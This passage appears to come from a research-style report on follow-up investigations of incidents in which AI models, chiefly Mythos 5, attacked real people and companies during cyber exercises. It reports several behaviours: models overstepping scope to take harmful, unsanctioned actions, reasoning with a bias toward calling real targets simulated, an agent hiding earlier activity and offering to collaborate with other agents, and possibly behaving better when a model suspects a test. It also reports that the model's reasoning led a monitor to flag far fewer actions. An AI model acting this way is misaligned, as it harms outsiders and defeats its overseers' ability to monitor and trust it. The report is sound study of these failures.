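Anthropic also looked for signs of belief in the model's internal activity. One tool translates this activity into a paragraph of ordinary language. Another measures how closely it resembles the activity that normally precedes a particular word, such as "perhaps". The first tool's output contained some indication that the environment was real for 44 of the 234 actions where the model's text called it simulated. The second detected signals of uncertainty at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in similar control text.

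Anthropic considers these results weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not express. The translation tool can invent things, and even an accurate translation may be ambiguous. For example, the tool sometimes described the model as "building a justification for continuing". That could reveal a hidden motive, or it could only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated.

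Smith, Chughtai and Nanda pointed out in 2025 that to measure how well a tool detects deception, researchers need examples in which they already know whether a model is being deceptive, which requires knowing what it believes and intends. The 19 percent that Anthropic found would be strong evidence if the translation tool reports doubts about realism in only 1 percent of cases where a model has none, but nearly worthless if it does so in 15 percent. Reading beliefs from a model's internals therefore needs its own error model, and nobody has a good supply of known beliefs to check one against.

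### Three models, three explanations

The first explanation looked parsimonious because it covered several models at once. The reruns showed that the models had gone wrong in different ways.

| Model | How it described its targets | What changed its behaviour little | What usually stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Signs that the internet was real | A flat statement that the host was real |
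| Internal research model | Parts of a replica, until it recognised a real company | The real company's name | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real, or permission to give up early on |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | A record showing an established business | A note prohibiting access |

In answers to follow-up questions, Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company 89 percent of the time and said 75 percent of the time that it had permission. When Anthropic added a record showing that the business had existed for years, the model acted against it about as often (69 versus 67 percent), so it did not need to believe it was in a simulation. A banner on the company's system denying permission reduced the rate to 23 percent, nearly all of it reading without changing anything, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. This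 is good evidence that the model's behaviour depended on permission, though not that it took much care over permission, since it questioned whether it was authorised in only 1.5 percent of reruns.

In the original run, the internal research model recognised a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of reruns, and in none when the company's name was replaced with a fictional one. The name therefore did matter, but the good outcome in the original run was partly luck. From that run alone, an observer could reasonably have inferred a stronger aversion to harming real people than the reruns support.

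The same model was willing to abandon its task when told it could. Its original target had shut down partway through, and Anthropic reran that part with an added instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty. The model always gave up within four turns, which would be odd if it had wanted to attack systems for the sake of it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the fourth incident, showed the same willingness without a rerun. It tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command did not work.

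Replaying one model's record with other models also helps show whether the behaviour came from the situation or the model. In reruns from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its harmful plan, Mythos 5 held back 23 percent of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85 percent, and the newer Opus 5 every time. The situation did not make the attack inevitable. But Opus 5 almost never held back at a similar point in the internal research model's record, so its good behaviour in one situation did not carry over to the other.

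### What survived of the first explanation

Anthropic still holds that the models were pursuing the tasks it had given them. It found no goals beyond those tasks, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. Its revised account adds that the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue, and that they were reckless about harm. By preferring the simplest explanation, Anthropic had therefore identified a goal that held up under closer study, but had misjudged how the models pursued it.

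The boundary between goal and fault is still unclear. "Recklessness" could describe a reward function that gives little weight to strangers, or a planner that ignores a weight it should apply. These would need different repairs, but both predict that the model will continue when harm is probable but not certain. The finding of no further goals is also an instance of the razor of silence, so it doesn't rule such goals out. A goal that would affect behavior only after the model had finished its task, or on a different kind of task, might not have been detectable in these runs.

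Experiments on training can at least show what makes the faults better or worse. Anthropic continued training one copy of the same partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more exercises in respecting limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. This copy averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic did not find a single cause of the bias. Milder forms appeared during training but did not become more common as it went on, which is some evidence against the idea that training directly rewarded them.

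### The same model in another institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident, though in this case the internet access was deliberate. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), a companion to AISI's later investigation, reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

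In this incident, an agent disguised some of its earlier activity and offered to collaborate with other agents. Both acts could serve either a hidden agenda or the assigned task, but UK AISI concluded that the agent was fundamentally trying to complete the task. In some runs, faulty instructions had made the task look impossible to complete without going out of scope, so AISI considered whether they caused the behavior. They cannot be the whole explanation, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed.

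AISI said in August that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reported replays designed to find out more. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary from which the model would resume its work. One was that the person it was targeting was a real human with no connection to the test. A simulator without internet access then supplied the results of the model's actions. They also asked the model directly about the situation.

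After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even when given all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 samples. The explicit prohibition therefore greatly reduced the attacks, while the facts about harm had no effect on them. This resembles what Anthropic found with Opus 4.7.

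Five of the six other models in this comparison also often attacked in conditions where they said that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the person was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A direct question may prompt a model to think about something it overlooks while working. In that case, the gap shows that the model can give the right answer, but not that it had that answer in mind when it acted.

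The errors in the model's reasoning are more revealing. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the person was real. Mythos 5 often argued, for example, that a project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant must belong to a simulated person, although many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as evidence of simulation, although the date was correct. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the person was simulated. Random mistakes should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion, so a bias towards conclusions that let the model continue explains the errors better than general carelessness does. Järviniemi and colleagues think the bias probably comes from a drive to complete tasks, but they say this is difficult to establish.

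They also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios to see how often each would carry an attack on an outsider through to its last stage. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. The latter two gave different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. Someone who saw only their behaviour would attribute the same goal to both, but judging by their stated reasons, GPT-5.5 would be more dangerous if the obstacles disappeared. An experiment could test this by removing the obstacles.

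### When the model suspects an experiment

All these methods depend on a model behaving in an experiment as it would elsewhere. If a model thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may do things it would not do to real people and so look worse than it is. It may also look better than it is, by behaving unusually well when it suspects that its conduct is being tested.

Both affect the comparison between Mythos 5 and its successors. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 31 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to say whether they would have gone as far in a real one. But the original incidents show that a model can be wrong when it says it is in a simulation, so Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators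 to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says that nothing is real.

In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often and attacked much less. Either better training or better detection of tests could explain the drop in attacks. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Running the same scenarios more often would not settle the disagreement, because both explanations predict good behaviour there. An experiment has to vary how much the models suspect a test. This can be hard with a model like OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which stated in its reasoning in 89 percent of AISI's runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Järviniemi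 and colleagues therefore left it out of their main replays of the incident.

Comparing runs where a model mentions a test with runs where it doesn't would help only if models reliably wrote down their suspicions. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 what the exercise was for, it said in 45 percent of answers that it was an alignment test, far more often than it had raised the idea while working. The question may have prompted the thought, or the model may have suspected a test all along without writing it down.

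A model's stated reasons can mislead automated monitors as well as people. Anthropic gave the record of the Mythos 5 incident to an automated monitor for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when the record included the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50 percent when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results.
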